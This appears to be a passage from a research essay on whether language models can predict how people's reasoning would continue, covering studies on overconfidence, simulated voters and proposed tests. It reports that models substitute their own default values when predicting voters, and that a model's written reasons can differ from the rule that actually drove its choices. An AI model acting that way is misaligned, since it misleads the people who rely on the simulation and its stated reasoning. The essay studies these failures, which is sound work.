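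The model also estimated how likely each student was to get the next step right. Its estimates averaged 69% with the short context and 83% with the long one, but the students got the step right only about 36% of the time. When asked for a yes-or-no prediction instead, the model was correct 54% of the time with the short context and 52.5% with the long one. Always predicting failure would have been correct about 64% of the time.

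Borchers and colleagues gave the model only brief instructions and did not train it on think-aloud data, so their results don't show how well a trained model could do, though they suggest trying such training. But telling the model more about the student's situation made it more overconfident, so longer recordings alone may not solve the problem.

### Twenty-eight elements of reasoning

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared complete records of reasoning. They wrote 30 problems: ten story problems with definite answers, ten that asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten open-ended cases. They collected 1,346 think-aloud records from people and 450 written records from 15 language models. GPT-4.1 scored each record from 0 to 2 on 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step, working backwards from a goal,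 and recognising the limits of one's knowledge.

The models used every element that people used. Adjusted for length, 25 of the 28 elements appeared more often in the models' records than in people's, and putting steps in order was 67% more common. Only awareness of the situation (by 22%) and self-awareness (by 7.5%) were more common in people's records.

Part of this gap may come from the difference between speech and writing. Li and colleagues point out that people leave well-practised steps unsaid. GPT-4.1 may also recognise elements more easily in tidy prose than in speech, much as language models missed many of the biology students' doubts.

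One problem was about a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts. A participant said it hurt because quick replies were how they stayed connected and felt reassured. A small model, Olmo-3-7B, also concluded that the friends had different communication styles. But it set out to analyse a situation "the user described", as an adviser to a stranger would, while the participant was thinking about their own friendship.

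People scored slightly higher for managing goals and for self-awareness on open-ended problems than on story problems, by 0.09 and 0.11, while the models scored lower by 0.39 and 0.16. The models also checked their work much less on open-ended problems, while people checked about as much on both. So a model may be least like a person on questions without a definite answer, which are the ones Leike wanted to simulate. Nobody had asked these models to imitate anyone, and most were fairly small, so the results show what training would have to change, but not whether training could change it.

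### Small departures add up

Even a model that imitates each step well can end up far from the person's reasoning. Suppose it has a 99% chance of taking the step the person would have taken, and never returns to the person's reasoning after a wrong step. The chance that it still matches the person after 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step the chance is about 90%, and at 95% it is less than 1%. After a wrong step, the model is continuing a train of thought that the person never had, so the person's recording gives it less and less guidance.

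This calculation is too pessimistic in some cases. People wouldn't repeat their own 100 steps exactly if they started again, and different routes often lead to the same conclusion. On some questions, a run that strays can also recover. If it has a 10% chance of recovering at each step, about 91% of runs will be on track after 100 steps. This kind of recovery is probably possible for the jobs figure, since almost any careful route leads to the official table. No such table exists for a question about selling kidneys, so a run that strays early is more likely to stay off track.

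A vote among many simulated people will cancel out much of the error if different runs err independently. But if they all drift in the same direction, adding more simulated people will only make the wrong result look more certain.

### Knowledge the person lacks

A model can also mispredict a person's reasoning by using knowledge the person lacks. The student who said "Two atoms" may not have known what to do next, but the model supplied a full solution. That solution might be a fair forecast if the student would have looked up the method within five minutes, but not if the student was working without help.

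A model that already contained the official jobs figure could still fairly forecast how someone with a search engine would reason about the politician's claim, but not how someone thinking alone would. Developers therefore need to limit the model to what the person could have known or found out.

Telling a model to "think like a novice" is unlikely to be enough, since GPT-4.1 was given such an instruction and still produced expert solutions. It would be safer to use questions about events after the model's training ended, and to give the model only the documents the person could consult.

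### Values the person does not hold

A model may replace the person's values with its own defaults, meaning the positions it takes when it isn't speaking for anyone. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how easily this happens when models predict votes. They used GPT-4o to invent biographies of 100 American voters, then asked four models about each voter in two ways. As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes or a no would be for that voter in the short and long term, and a formula combined the estimates into a vote.

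In one version, the formula was a weighted average. Suppose a model scores "yes" at 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and "no" at 60 and 50. If the short term counts for 80%, "no" wins 58 to 48. If the long term counts for 80%, "yes" wins 72 to 52.

On policies that experts disagree about, the trustee votes moved towards each model's default when the formula gave most weight to the long term. The table shows how often the predicted votes matched that default.

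| Model | As delegate | As trustee, long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Support for universal healthcare rose from about 65% to 100% in three of the models, although 36 of the 100 invented voters were Republicans. Fulay and colleagues found that Republican and lower-income voters accounted for much of the overall shift.

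The trustee votes also moved towards expert opinion on subjects where experts largely agree. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Some real voters might move the same way if they studied the evidence. But the models' defaults already matched the experts on these subjects, so the study can't show whether the votes moved because of better reasoning or a pull towards those defaults.

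Fulay's voters were invented, so nobody can check what they would have concluded. Asking what is good for someone in the long term is also different from asking what they would think after three hours. Still, near-unanimity on contested policies is suspicious. When nearly 200 real Pennsylvania voters deliberated in 2025, they moved in different political directions on different policies and came to nothing like this agreement.

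Attempts to improve a model's reasoning could make this problem harder to see. Li and colleagues gave models advice based on the patterns in successful reasoning, and the strongest group's scores on dilemmas rose by 18.8 percentage points. Because dilemmas have no answer key, the researchers had GPT-4.1 grade the answers against ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also worded the advice. Part of the gain could therefore come from answers becoming more like Claude's. A developer who used a score like this to make simulated citizens more thoughtful might instead be making them agree with another model.

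### Giving the model longer to think

Models can now sustain very demanding reasoning. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by OpenAI that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. So extrapolation now depends less on how long a model can reason than on whether extra thinking changes its judgments the way extra time changes people's.

Evidence on this comes from judgments about broken rules. In Flanagan's experiment, people who had to wait before answering gave more weight to a rule's text and less to its purpose than people in a hurry. Nunes and colleagues varied how much reasoning models did before judging such cases. This made no detectable difference for most models. For GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5, more reasoning shifted judgments towards the rule's purpose, the opposite of the effect in people.

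The comparison isn't exact, because the people who waited also had to justify their answers in writing, and the models were giving their own judgments rather than imitating anyone. But it shows that increasing a model's thinking budget is not a reliable substitute for giving a person more time. Telling models they were under time pressure also had mixed effects. It reproduced the human pattern most clearly in smaller models, where the effect depended heavily on the wording of the instructions.

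In another experiment, Nunes and colleagues compared how much answers varied among 115 people and among repeated runs of four models. Even after they adjusted each model's randomness to match people's as closely as possible, the models' answers varied only about half to three-fifths as much as people's, although the difference was statistically clear for only two of the four. A mini-public of copies of one model may therefore agree too easily. Leike's written backgrounds are meant to restore the variety, but a developer would have to check that they do.

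### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

Leike thought simulated discussions had the advantage that anyone could read them and see what went wrong. This works only if the written reasoning is what led to the conclusion.

Li and colleagues found a reason to doubt that language models can continue human reasoning as the person would. People's reasoning was much less coherent when they got a problem wrong (average score 1.02) than when they got it right (1.81), but for the models the difference was only 0.18. The researchers suggest that models may produce consistent text by default, which could hide failed reasoning from a reader. However, when the models answered wrongly, they checked individual steps 71% less and assessed their overall progress 44% less, so a reader would do better to look for missing checks than for contradictions.

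Coherence is only indirect evidence, since a coherent argument for a wrong answer may still be the argument that produced it. Zhu's team provides a clearer case with a model trained on artificial choices, because the researchers knew the rule behind those choices. The model predicted the choices almost perfectly but mostly gave reasons other than that rule.

Developers could test whether a step in a continuation affects its conclusion by changing that step. Suppose the simulated person concludes that the politician's claim is misleading after reading that most of the new jobs are part-time. The developers could change "part-time" to "full-time" and have the model continue from there several times. If it still reaches the same conclusion every time, the step probably didn't matter, and nobody should cite it as the reason the person would change their mind.

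### A fair test

None of these studies compared a model's continuation with what the same person concluded after thinking longer. DeliberationBench, the 2026 project that used real deliberative polls as a standard, comes close, but it tested how chatbots influence people rather than whether a model can predict their later views.

A direct test would be affordable. Suppose 100 people each consider four claims about events after the model's training ended. They think aloud for five minutes about each claim and then say whether it is true. The researchers give the recordings to the model and seal its predictions. Each person then spends three hours alone on each claim, with a search engine that logs their searches, and answers again. The three-hour sessions would total 1,200 hours and cost $24,000 at $20 an hour.

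The table shows how the results might look if people changed 80 of their 400 answers. The numbers are invented.

| Prediction | Reversals caught (of 80) | False alarms (of 320) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| The correct answer | 40 | 60 | 75% |
| Most common slow answer among the other participants | 45 | 45 | 80% |
| Model, given only the fast answer | 45 | 35 | 82.5% |
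| Model, given someone else's recording | 46 | 36 | 82.5% |
| Model, given the person's own recording | 50 | 20 | 87.5% |

In this example, the person's own recording clearly helps. In the row above, the model instead reads a recording by another person who gave the same fast answer to the same question. If that recording helped just as much, the model would be learning only how people in general think about the claim. Transcripts already help models predict the choice a speaker is about to make, so a good score on the fast answers would be weak evidence that a model can continue a person's reasoning.

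The other participants' slow answers are a demanding baseline because a model given a new question would not have such answers to use. A model that only matched this baseline could still be useful for Leike's purpose of estimating what a group would decide, but matching it would not show that the model can continue one person's reasoning.

The test would also need two control groups, one that answers each question twice without the extra three hours and one that spends the first five minutes in silence.

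The researchers should run the same test on value questions, leaving out the row for the correct answer. They should also record each person's view after ten minutes, half an hour and three hours, and have the model predict all three. If its predictions beat the baselines at ten minutes but not at three hours, the researchers would know roughly how far beyond a five-minute recording they can trust the model on value questions.
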